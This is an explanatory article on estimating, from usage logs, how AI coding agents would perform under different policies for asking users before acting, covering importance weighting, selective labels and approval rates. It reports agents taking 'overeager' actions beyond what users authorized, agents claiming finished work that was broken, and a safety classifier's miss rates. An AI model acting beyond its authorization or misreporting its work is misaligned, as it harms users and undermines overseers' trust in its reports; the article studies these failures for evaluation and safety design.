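# Estimating from logs how a different check-in policy would have worked for an AI agent's users

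## What does it mean to evaluate a check-in policy from logs?

An AI coding agent writes and runs software for a user, often over dozens of steps, and at many of those steps it can either go ahead or stop and ask. For example, before running a command that deletes an old build folder, it can show the user the command and wait for approval, or it can just run it. The company that makes the agent has set it to ask before most commands like this, and wants to know what would have happened over the past month if the agent had asked half as often. Users would have had fewer interruptions, but some might have lost folders they needed. The company has records of that month, but they only show what happened when the agent asked before most of these commands.

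OpenAI described "large productivity costs" when agents stop every few minutes to wait for authorization, and gave this as a reason for letting its coding agent Codex send approval requests to a second agent instead of the user.

Evaluating a check-in policy from logs is a case of off-policy evaluation (OPE), which means estimating how one decision rule would perform from data recorded under a different one. The methods come largely from reinforcement learning, and people have applied them to news recommendation, ad placement and medical treatment. Work on language models is recent. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sets out to estimate an agent's expected result under a new policy without running that policy, and *OTROPE* (2026) poses a similar problem for language models in general. In both, the policy determines what text a model produces.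 Very few studies have applied OPE to the narrower choice of whether to consult the user.

### Two outcomes, one record

A check-in is when the agent stops and asks the user to approve, choose or clarify before it continues. A decision point is a step at which the agent could either check in or act without asking. The check-in policy, or autonomy policy, is the rule, fixed or learned, that gives the probability of checking in at each decision point. The logged policy is the one that was running when the data was collected, and the target policy is the alternative being evaluated.

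Let $X$ be all the information available to the agent at a decision point, and let $A$ be 1 if the agent checks in and 0 if it acts. The logged policy is $\pi_0$ and the target policy is $\pi$, so $\pi(1 \mid x)$ is the target policy's probability of checking in when $X = x$. The propensity, $\pi_0(A \mid X)$, is the probability that the logged policy assigned to the action it took. If an agent asks before each file deletion with probability 0.3, the propensity is 0.3 when it asks and 0.7 when it deletes the file without asking. If the agent always asks before deletions, the propensity is always 1.

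Each decision point has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$ if the agent asks and $Y(0)$ if it acts. Only the outcome of the chosen action $A$ occurs, so the log contains $Y(A)$ and can never contain the other. In the invented example below, the numbers are minutes of the user's time, including answering the question and making any repairs over the following week.

| Step | Minutes lost if the agent asks | Minutes lost if it acts |
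|---|---|---|
| Install a listed dependency | 2 | 0 |
| Run the test suite | 2 | 0 |
| Delete the old build folder | 2 | 10 |
| Push to a branch that colleagues share | 2 | 30 |

An agent that asks every time takes up 2 minutes of its user's time per step. Three other policies each ask half as often. Deciding by coin toss at each step takes up 6 minutes on average, asking only before the deletion and the push takes up 1, and asking only before the two harmless steps takes up 11. "Half as often" is therefore too vague to define a target policy. A log from the agent that always asked contains only the middle column, so apart from any clues in the users' answers, it can't be used to tell the 1-minute policy from the 11-minute one.

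The quantity to estimate is the target policy's value, meaning the average outcome it would produce on a stated measure and over a stated period. For a single decision point,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(1 \mid X)\,Y(1) + \pi(0 \mid X)\,Y(0)\big].$$

The expectation is over the situations the agent encounters. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) gives the same definition for any number of actions and explains why it can't be computed directly. The log supplies a sample of contexts and the designer knows $\pi$, but feedback exists only for the action the system took. Importance weighting is the standard way to handle the missing feedback, provided the logged policy sometimes took each action.

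A real task has many decision points, $t = 1, \dots, T$, and the target becomes $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y_1 + \dots + Y_T]$. The subscript means that the average is over whole histories as $\pi$ would have produced them, because an agent that skips a question at step 3 may be in a different situation by step 4.

### Three questions that sound alike

The company asked what would have happened if the agent had checked in half as often. Literally, this question is about last month, but the company probably wants to know what to ship next month. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) sorts such questions by whether they concern the past or the future, and by whether they concern a population, a subgroup or an individual. Its examples are patients and medications, but the same categories apply to users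 and check-ins.

The average over all users is $V(\pi)$ as defined above, and a company needs it when picking a default. But it can hide large differences between users. Suppose a new policy saves 90 users 5 minutes a week each but takes 30 minutes a week more from each of 10 others. The average is still a saving of 1.5 minutes a week per user.

For a person choosing a setting, the relevant quantity is its future value to that person, $V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y_1 + \dots + Y_T \mid \text{user } i]$. Data about one person are scarce, so an analyst often estimates a related quantity instead. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026), a study of how to compare language models from usage records, distinguishes a model's average value over everyone from its average value given an observed context, and recommends the second for personalization. That is still an average over people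 and tasks that look alike in the data, and those people can want different things from an agent. Parbhoo and colleagues add that an average may be the wrong summary for an individual, who may care about the whole spread of possible results. For example, a user might tolerate a slow week but not the loss of a database.

Another kind of question concerns a single past episode. For example, if the agent deleted a folder without asking and the user needed it, would a check-in have saved the folder? The answer is $Y(1)$ for an episode where the agent acted and the result is already known, or, as an average over episodes that look the same, $\mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid X = x, A = 0, Y = y]$. Estimating it requires holding the circumstances of the episode fixed, including those nobody recorded, such as how closely the user was reading. Parbhoo and colleagues describe how to do this by inferring the hidden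 circumstances from what happened, substituting the other policy, and working out the result again. This requires a model of how outcomes arise, which the log alone does not supply.

Even a very large experiment may not show whether asking would have prevented Tuesday's failure. Suppose randomized tests show that tasks succeed 80% of the time whether or not the agent asks before acting (the figures are invented). The same 20% of tasks may fail either way because they are hard, in which case asking would not have helped on Tuesday. Or the tasks that fail when the agent asks may all be different from those that fail when it doesn't, in which case asking would certainly have prevented Tuesday's failure. The experiment's results are consistent with both possibilities. If we assume that asking never turns a success into a failure, we can rule out the second, because equal success rates would then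 mean that asking changed no task's outcome. But that assumption can be false, for example when a user in a hurry approves the wrong thing.

Most OPE research answers the question about averages. Its results are easy to misread as answers to the other two.

### What "the policy" is in a current product

Check-in policies in current products layer several rules, unlike the single rule discussed so far. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Another mode allows file edits without asking, and plan mode is for exploring code before changing it. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. A fifth mode refuses any action the agent would otherwise ask about, and the last, meant for isolated machines,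 skips nearly all checks.

The permission mode is one of up to six steps that each tool call passes through, according to Anthropic's documentation for developers: hooks (scripts that users or organizations install), rules that deny, rules that force a question, the permission mode, rules that allow, and finally a callback through which the user or an application decides. Any step can settle whether the call runs or pass it to the next step. A rule that forces a question still applies in the mode that skips nearly all other checks.

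The model, Anthropic, the user and the user's employer all help determine whether the agent checks in. The model chooses which commands to propose and can ask the user questions on its own initiative. Anthropic sets the product's built-in rules, while the user and employer set modes and saved rules. These influences are not independent. Anthropic notes that auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so a user who changes the setting also changes the model's behavior. Check-ins also depend on the session's history. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, and a user who picks "don't ask again" removes a whole class of later check-ins.

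OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that limits what Codex can technically do and an approval policy that controls when Codex must ask for approval. Users can set Codex to ask before running any command outside a known-safe set, to ask when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never to ask. They can also route eligible requests to a reviewer agent.

The company that wants to halve its check-ins could retrain the model, loosen the classifier or change the default mode. These are different target policies even if they lead to the same number of questions. For example, a new default doesn't affect users who have already picked their own mode. Some steps are also neither asking nor acting, because a classifier or a deny rule can block an action without consulting anyone, and the agent then looks for another route. An analyst has to treat blocking as a third action or leave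 those steps out and say so.

### What a usable log contains

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a general system built at Microsoft for learning from logged decisions, such as which news story to show. For each decision, the system logs the context, the action, the probability of choosing that action and the reward, but a layered agent policy requires logging a few more things.

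| Field | Example for the deleted folder | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Context at the decision | The command, the task so far, what the agent knew of the folder | To work out what the target policy would have done in the same spot |
| Action taken | Asked | To know which potential outcome is on record |
| Its probability | 0.7 | To reweight the record for another policy |
| Policy version | Model, classifier and app release | To keep different logged policies apart |
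| User setting | Manual mode, two saved allow rules | To separate the user's choices from the agent's |
| User response | Approved after 40 seconds | To count the cost of asking and follow what came next |
| Later outcomes | Folder restored from backup the next day | To compute the value |

An analyst can easily overlook which version of the policy produced each record. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By early December 2026, new versions started interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor in auto mode. Pooling records from both periods mixes two very different logged policies.

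The telemetry that customers can export from these products covers part of the table. Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents that Claude Code can emit an event for each permission decision, with separate codes for a one-time yes, a standing yes, a no and a dismissed prompt. The listed attributes do not include a probability. Automatic decisions carry the code "config", which covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, the permission mode and approvals from earlier in the session, without indicating which applied. The command text and app version are both off by default. In sessions that run through the developer kit, a call that matches an old standing approval keeps the code for a user's yes, so a careless count would include check-ins that never took place. Codex's telemetry, also optional, records whether configuration or the user settled each decision, and which approval policy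 the conversation started with. Vendors' internal records may be fuller.

Older systems had similar problems. Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft found that complex pipelines often log the final result instead of the algorithm's own choice. For example, editors at the news site MSN sometimes locked a story in position, and a typical system would have recorded only their override. An agent's log has the same problem if it shows that a command was blocked but not whether the model, a rule or the user blocked it. Logs can also mislead when rewards arrive at different speeds, because the faster action looks better. The Microsoft system therefore waited a fixed time before passing on any record. In an agent's logs, this bias could favor acting without asking, because an agent that acts finishes sooner than one that waits for an answer, and the damage from a bad deletion may surface days later.

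### Why not just run the experiment?

The usual way to compare two policies is an A/B test. The company gives the new policy to a random share of users, leaves the rest on the old one and compares the averages. Because the assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance in everything except the policy, so the comparison doesn't require propensities or potential outcomes.

Agarwal and colleagues at Cornell name two drawbacks of testing a policy on live users. First, a bad policy harms real users while the test runs. A coding agent that asks too little, for example, might delete a database. Second, each test uses part of the traffic and should last long enough to cover weekly patterns of use, which limits how many tests a company can run. Jin and Syrgkanis similarly observe that experiments that override a user's choice of model are costly and disruptive, and therefore stay small.

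The number of candidate policies is the stronger reason to want an estimate first. If an agent handles ten kinds of command and could ask or act on each, there are already 1,024 fixed policies, even without counting thresholds or differences between users. A/B testing needs data in proportion to the number of policies. If every candidate is evaluated from the same randomized log, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of that number. Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft estimate that evaluating a billion policies this way takes as much data as 21 A/B tests. That figure assumes that each decision is independent of the others and that the logged policy gives every action some minimum probability. They point out that if the minimum is zero, one cannot correctly evaluate arbitrary policies from the log.

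A company could use such estimates to discard most of its 1,024 candidate policies and save live tests for the two or three that look best. But the estimates predict future performance only while users, tasks and the rest of the system stay roughly the same, and a coding agent's model and default settings can both change within a few months.

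## What does a log reveal when the agent asks, and when it acts without asking?

When an agent asks before deleting a folder, the log records the user's answer, which may be a yes, a no or something more specific, such as an instruction to keep one of the files. When the agent deletes the folder without asking, there is no answer to record. The user may interrupt the agent, restore the folder or complain later, but often the log contains no reaction at all. That can mean the user was content, didn't notice, repaired the damage outside the tool or hasn't missed the folder yet.

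| What happened | Evidence of what the user wanted | Evidence of what the action did |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked and the user approved | A yes | Later outcomes |
| The agent asked and the user refused | A no, sometimes with a reason | None, because the action never ran |
| The agent acted and the user reacted | An interruption, reversal or complaint | Later outcomes |
| The agent acted and the user did nothing | None | Later outcomes, if anyone measured them |

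Studies that rely on users' reactions also miss failures that nobody noticed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 real sessions and counted a misalignment only where a developer visibly corrected, rejected or overrode the agent.

It can also be hard to tell which of the agent's decisions a user is reacting to. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The most common reason for stepping in, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A user who interrupts at step 12 may therefore be reacting to something the agent decided at step 2.

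### Selective labels

Research on court decisions has a similar gap. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and researchers can observe whether the defendant fails to return to court only if the judge releases them. A researcher comparing an algorithm with the judges therefore has no outcomes for jailed defendants. The released defendants are not a random sample either, since judges may have reacted to things that are not in the file.

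The records therefore show how often defendants with features $X$ fail to appear given that a judge released them, $P(Y \mid X, D = 1)$, but the algorithm's designer needs $P(Y \mid X)$. Agents are easier to study than judges in one way, because a company can in principle log everything the agent knew when it decided. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision was based on. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, the records contain no outcomes of that kind to reweight. Similarly, if an agent never asks before a certain kind of command, the log contains no users' answers about such commands.

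*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The analyst starts with the cases of the most lenient judge, who released the most defendants and so has the most observed outcomes. The algorithm then picks which of the released defendants to jail, until it has jailed as many as a stricter judge would. Every defendant who remains free has a known outcome, so the analyst can compare the algorithm's failure rate directly with the stricter judge's. The method works if cases are assigned to judges at random, and it can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

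The log gets a label, the user's approval or refusal, only when the agent takes the cautious option and asks. An analyst could start with the version of the agent that asked most often, remove check-ins in the order a bolder policy would drop them, and count the refusals among those removed. Researchers are still working on the general problem of evaluation data that come from the same decision system people hope to improve. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new methods for this problem by Ben-Michael and colleagues, with an application to criminal justice.

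### Apple tasting

In *Apple tasting*, Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000) studied one-sided feedback as a learning problem. A learner must taste or discard each apple in a series. It loses by tasting a bad apple or discarding a good one, but it learns whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For an agent, asking the user corresponds to tasting the apple.

Suppose exactly one kind of command, out of an unlimited number, needs a check-in, and the agent has to find out which. If it learned the right answer after every decision, it could act without asking and make only one mistake. But if it learns the answer only when it asks, it could keep acting without asking and repeat the same mistake forever, so it has to ask about some commands that probably don't need a check-in. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) proved that in the worst case the expected number of mistakes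 then grows with the square root of the number of decisions, even for the best possible method. Over 10,000 decisions, that is on the order of 100 mistakes instead of one.

The reverse case is much easier. If every kind of command but one needs a check-in, an agent that starts by asking every time makes only one mistake, because its first needless question identifies the exception. Asking too often produces the evidence needed to correct it, unlike asking too rarely. The problem is milder for real agents, because some users do complain when an agent should have asked.

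### From a cautious log to a bolder policy

Users' answers can help evaluate a policy that asks less. Take a log of $n$ requests from an agent that always asked, and let $R_i$ be 1 if the user approved request $i$ and 0 if the user refused. A simple estimate of how often the target policy would have run an action that the user refused is

$$\hat U(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - \pi(1 \mid X_i)\big)\,(1 - R_i).$$

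For example, suppose users refused 30 of 1,000 requests, and two candidate policies would each have skipped 500 of the 1,000. If one policy's 500 include 2 of the refusals and the other's include 25, the agent would have taken a refused action in an estimated 0.2% of the 1,000 cases under the first policy and 2.5% under the second. The log can therefore be used to distinguish policies that ask equally often.

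When the user approves a request, the action runs, so its later outcomes are probably close to what would have followed without a question, apart from the time the question took. When the user refuses, the log contains the objection but not the damage the action would have done. The estimate also ignores any effect of skipping a question on later steps.

When an agent acts without asking, its log is much less useful for evaluating a policy of asking first. Suppose an agent deleted 1,000 folders without asking and users complained about 8 of the deletions. If users complain about 80% of unwanted deletions, 10 were unwanted, but if they complain about 10%, 80 were. The log doesn't contain the complaint rate, so it can't show whether asking could have prevented 10 unwanted deletions or 80. It also doesn't show how long users would have taken to answer or how carefully they would have read the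 question.

### Is approval a good measure of quality?

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports on a week of interactive sessions with the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The agent asked for permission on 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. Every 1,000 tool calls therefore produced about 158 answers, fewer than 5 of them refusals. The newly announced feature will make answers rarer, because a language model now reviews actions that no rule covers. In a week of use inside Amazon, about 30% of actions went through this review, and the model referred about 2% of those to the user, or roughly 6 in every 1,000 actions.

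The figures for Claude Code are similar. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate might only show that the agent asks too often. But Anthropic also suspects that many users approve by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. That contrast shows that users will say no, but it's weaker evidence that they overlook bad commands, since rejecting a plan can be an ordinary way to ask for a revision.

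Surveys provide more direct evidence of inattention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review, so the users who may be most interested in a bolder policy are likely to give the least informative approvals. These are self-reports from a sample that was not meant to represent all developers.

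In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), about 48% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. They also want tools to distinguish refusing one action from rejecting the whole approach. If a log records only a "no", an analyst can't tell whether the user would have accepted a slightly different command.

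Measuring how often users approve actions they shouldn't requires knowing which actions those are. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the day's stated goals, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the goals, or 40%. They also approved about 94% of the necessary actions, so roughly one in five of their approvals was for an action outside the task. That share depends on how many such actions Yan included. The participants were not developers, but most of the 1,053 paid testers in a coding experiment by Anthropic also approved a dangerous command.

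Not all of those 96 approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have liked the idea. Yan distinguishes whether the task authorized an action from whether the person wanted it. An analyst who counts "unwanted actions" has to choose one of these standards.

Missed refusals can bias an estimate badly. Let $u$ be the true share of requests that are unwanted, $s$ the probability that a user refuses an unwanted request, and $f$ the probability that a user refuses a wanted one. The refusal rate in the log is then $d = su + f(1 - u)$, which gives

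$$u = \frac{d - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose users never refuse a wanted action, so $f = 0$, and the log has a refusal rate of 3%. If users catch 60% of unwanted requests, 5% of requests are unwanted. If they catch 15%, 20% are unwanted. (These catch rates are invented.) If the catch rate were the same for all actions, the ranking of policies would still be correct, but in Yan's study participants refused only 12% of the airport calls and 79% of the public posts about the user's travel. An estimate based on refusals will therefore be too favorable to a policy that stops asking about the actions users approve without thinking.

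Approval rates are also a poor target for the agent. An agent with 970 approvals out of 1,000 requests can raise its rate from 97% to 98.5% by making 1,000 more requests that nobody would refuse. An agent that asked only when it had real doubts would probably have a lower approval rate and waste less of its users' time.

### Scoring a new rule on recorded actions

Another way to use logs is to run a new rule on recorded actions and see what it would decide about each. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports such a test of the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode. A quick filter checks each action first, and a slower stage reviews whatever the filter flags and writes out its reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, the full classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.4%, or about 40 calls. It missed 17%, or about 9, of 52 real "overeager"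 actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The quick filter alone missed only 6.6%, but its false-positive rate was 8.5%. Because the actions were already recorded, Anthropic could compare both versions without exposing anyone to either.

The 52 actions are a small sample. With $\hat p = 9/52$, $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion, is

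$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

which runs from about 9% to 30%. Even that range assumes that the 52 are a random draw from all overeager actions, and they are not. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a later check had flagged it. Actions that an employee approved without reading, and that nobody flagged afterwards, could not get into the set. If those are harder to recognize, the true miss rate is higher than the test suggests, but the test can't settle this.

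In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One cause was that the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as a standing preference, a mistake that Salerno and colleagues warn about.

An analyst can't work out the value of a policy from a miss rate alone. They would also need to know how severe the misses are and how often overeager actions occur in ordinary work, which they can't estimate from a hand-picked set of 52. A classifier that lets an agent overwrite nine scratch files has the same miss rate as one that lets it delete nine databases. The test also stops at the recorded action, whereas in real use Claude would look for another route after a block, which might take a few seconds or lead to a worse command. And the recorded actions come from situations that the old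 policy, not the new one, helped to create.

### Choosing an outcome

A company therefore has to decide what it wants to estimate before it picks a method. Each of the obvious measures can mislead.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Task success | The agent may report success on broken work |
| User time | A long wait for an answer may be careful reading or a coffee break |
| Reversals | Nobody can undo a sent email, so the worst actions may never count |
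| Unwanted actions | The count depends on who does the labeling and by what standard |
| Ratings | Few users may give them, and those who do may not know what went wrong |

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of respondents said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. If a company accepts the agent's own report as the outcome, a policy of never asking can look excellent even when the work is incomplete.

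The number of prompts doesn't always reflect how much time users spend. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules in advance, which cut their prompts from 18 to about 11. Their total time, including writing the rules, was 13 seconds shorter on average, with an interval from 46 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. Users' own impressions of time are unreliable too. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced open-source developers thought AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer with the tools.

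Ratings can miss large differences in safety. In Yan's study, participants who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action, but there was no reliable difference in how much control the two groups felt they had. Low reversal counts are also hard to interpret, because users have to discover an action before they can undo it, and only 20% of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

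A single score in minutes, like the one in the folder example, requires converting each kind of harm into minutes. It's safer to estimate time, damage and completed work separately and convert them afterward, because a user who disagrees with the company about how many minutes a lost file should count for can redo just the last step.

### When users rate only the whole session

Suppose a company chooses ratings, and users give one at the end of each session. If a session with four decision points gets 3 out of 5, the rating doesn't show which decisions earned it. An analyst can credit the whole rating to the last step and apply an ordinary OPE method, but the estimate will usually be noisy. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*. Methods based on importance weights multiply each reward by how much more or less likely the target policy was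 to take the actions that led to it. A reward at step 2 needs only two of these factors, but a final rating needs one for every step in the session. Gao and colleagues prove that spreading the rewards over the steps gives an estimate with no more variance than using the final rating alone, under conditions that include nonnegative average rewards.

The rewards for individual steps are missing, so their method reconstructs them. If $G$ is the final rating and $r_t$ the unseen reward at step $t$, the method assumes

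$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can give later steps less weight. A neural network proposes a reward for each step so that the sum matches the rating. Many splits would fit: with $\gamma = 1$, a rating of 3 over four steps could be 1, 1, 1, 0 or 0, 1, 1, 1. The method therefore uses a second network to find similar moments in other sessions, and pushes the reconstructed rewards toward values that fit those sessions' ratings. Any existing OPE method can then use the result.

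Gao and colleagues tested this method on brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, on a tutoring system for college students and in a simulation. The method estimated human feedback significantly more accurately than existing methods did on their own. None of these tests involved check-ins, and two of the method's assumptions may not hold for a coding agent. It treats a rating as a sum of separate rewards, but a user who loses a database may give the lowest rating however well the other steps went. It also requires a rating for every session. If mostly delighted or angry users leave one, the company again has a selective labels problem, this time in the outcome it chose to measure.

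## How does importance weighting estimate the result of a different policy?

A company can get the wrong answer about whether asking or acting works better if it just compares the average outcome of steps where the agent asked with that of steps where it acted. In an invented example, a log covers 1,000 decision points. Half are routine steps, such as running tests, where the agent asked with probability 0.5. The other half are risky steps, such as deleting a folder, where it asked with probability 0.9. The outcome is 1 if the step went well, counting both the result and any interruption, and 0 if it didn't.

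| Type of step | What the agent did | Records | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Asked | 250 | 0.7 |
| Routine | Acted | 250 | 0.9 |
| Risky | Asked | 450 | 0.6 |
| Risky | Acted | 50 | 0.3 |

The average outcome is 0.80 over the 300 steps where the agent acted and 0.64 over the 700 where it asked. But 250 of those 300 steps were routine, so acting looks good mainly because the agent seldom did it on risky steps. An agent that always acted would average 0.9 on the routine half of its steps and 0.3 on the risky half, or 0.60 overall. Always asking would average 0.65, and acting on routine steps while asking on risky ones would average 0.75.

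In this example, an analyst can read the right figures off the table. Real contexts are too varied for that, since hardly any two steps involve the same command in the same state of the same project. Importance weighting gets the same figures from the propensities. The calculation below treats each decision point separately. When a task contains many decision points, their weights multiply.

### Reweighting the records

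An agent that always acted would take all 500 risky steps without asking. The log contains only 50 such steps, so each has to count ten times. Each of the 250 routine steps where the agent acted counts twice, and steps where it asked count zero times. These numbers are the importance weights,

$$W_i = \frac{\pi(A_i \mid X_i)}{\pi_0(A_i \mid X_i)}.$$

For a risky step where the agent acted, the weight is $1/0.1 = 10$. The estimate is the average of the weighted outcomes:

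$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,Y_i.$$

For always acting, this gives $(250 \times 2 \times 0.9 + 50 \times 10 \times 0.3)/1000 = 0.60$. For always asking, the weights are 2 on routine steps and $1/0.9$ on risky ones, and the estimate is 0.65. The estimate for the mixed policy is the routine-step part of the first calculation plus the risky-step part of the second, which is 0.75. Researchers call this method inverse propensity scoring (IPS). *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) credits it to a 1952 paper on sampling by Horvitz and Thompson.

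IPS is unbiased, which means that its errors average out to zero over many logs of the same kind. To see why, take all the steps with the same context $x$. The logged policy chose action $a$ in a share $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ of them, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[W\,Y \mid X = x\right] = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid X = x] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid X = x].$$

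The propensity cancels, leaving the outcome that the target policy would produce in that context. Averaging over contexts gives $V(\pi)$.

The cancellation works only if the propensities are correct and the logged policy had some chance of taking each action the target policy would take, because a propensity of zero can't be cancelled. The first equality also requires that, among steps with the same $X$, the agent's choice was unrelated to how well each action would have turned out. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that standard OPE methods assume this. The assumption fails if, for example, the agent was more willing to delete a folder because it could see that the folder had a backup, but the log doesn't include the backup.

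### How many records does the estimate really use?

Half of the estimate for always acting depends on 50 records, and if a few of those had turned out differently, the estimate would move noticeably. The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision as a number of equally weighted records:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

For always acting, the weights add up to $250 \times 2 + 50 \times 10 = 1000$ and their squares add up to $250 \times 4 + 50 \times 100 = 6000$. The effective sample size is therefore $1000^2/6000$, or about 167, compared with the 300 logged steps where the agent acted. For always asking, it is about 643, compared with 700 logged steps where the agent asked, because the logged policy already asked most of the time.

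*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2014) recommends a simple 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus $1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $W_iY_i$. The estimates are then 0.60 ± 0.09 for always acting and 0.65 ± 0.05 for always asking, so the log isn't enough to tell which is better. To compare two policies, an analyst should take the difference record by record, because both estimates use the same log. The mixed policy beats always asking by 0.10, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.18. These intervals assume that the steps are independent, which is optimistic if many of them come from the same user.

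A very low effective sample size is a reason to discard an estimate. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows the statistician Art Owen in rejecting any estimate whose effective sample size is below 1% of the log. The policy of always acting passes, at 17%. But an estimate can pass overall and still rest on little data for some kinds of steps. For risky steps alone, the effective sample size is only 50.

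A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether answers logged from one language model could be used to rank other models and prompts on 4,961 user questions. For the policies that differed from the logged one, the raw effective sample size was below 1%. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the weighted estimates still put only 47% of pairs in the right order, about the same as chance. The logged model had rarely written the kind of answer the others would write, and smoothing can't supply those missing answers. Landesberg and Narayan expect weighting to remain usable where the choice is narrow, such as which tool to call, and a check-in policy's choice is very narrow because the agent either asks or acts.

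### Clipping and self-normalized weights

One way to limit the influence of a few records is to cap, or clip, the weights. Li and colleagues describe an equivalent step, replacing every propensity below some floor with the floor itself. They note that this adds a small bias but can greatly reduce the variance.

The bias from clipping can be substantial. In the example, a cap of 5 makes the 50 risky steps where the agent acted count as 250 steps instead of 500, which lowers the estimate for always acting from 0.60 to 0.525. It also lowers the standard error from 0.045 to 0.032. Clipping at 5 gives a lower mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) here only for logs with fewer than about 185 records.

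Clipping pulls estimates toward zero, so it can make a policy look worse than it is when the company counts successes and better than it is when the company counts failures. For example, always acting would fail on 40% of steps, but the clipped estimate is 22.5%. A company that measures damage or lost minutes could easily ship an unsafe policy because of this bias.

Another option is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

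$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i W_i\,Y_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

Swaminathan and Joachims proposed this self-normalized estimator for logged decisions in 2015. It helps when the log happens to contain too many or too few heavily weighted records. Suppose the agent happened to act on 60 risky steps instead of 50. The weights for always acting then add up to 1,100. If every step had gone well, IPS would estimate a success rate of 110%, while the self-normalized estimator would give 100%.

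This corrects the scale of the estimate but not the mix of steps. With 60 risky steps and the original success rates, IPS gives 0.63 and the self-normalized estimator gives 0.57, because risky steps still make up too much of the total. The estimator has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows, and its standard error in the example is 0.041, slightly lower than that of IPS. In simulations, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found that self-normalizing sometimes reduced error when weights were extreme, but sometimes made no difference or made the results slightly worse.

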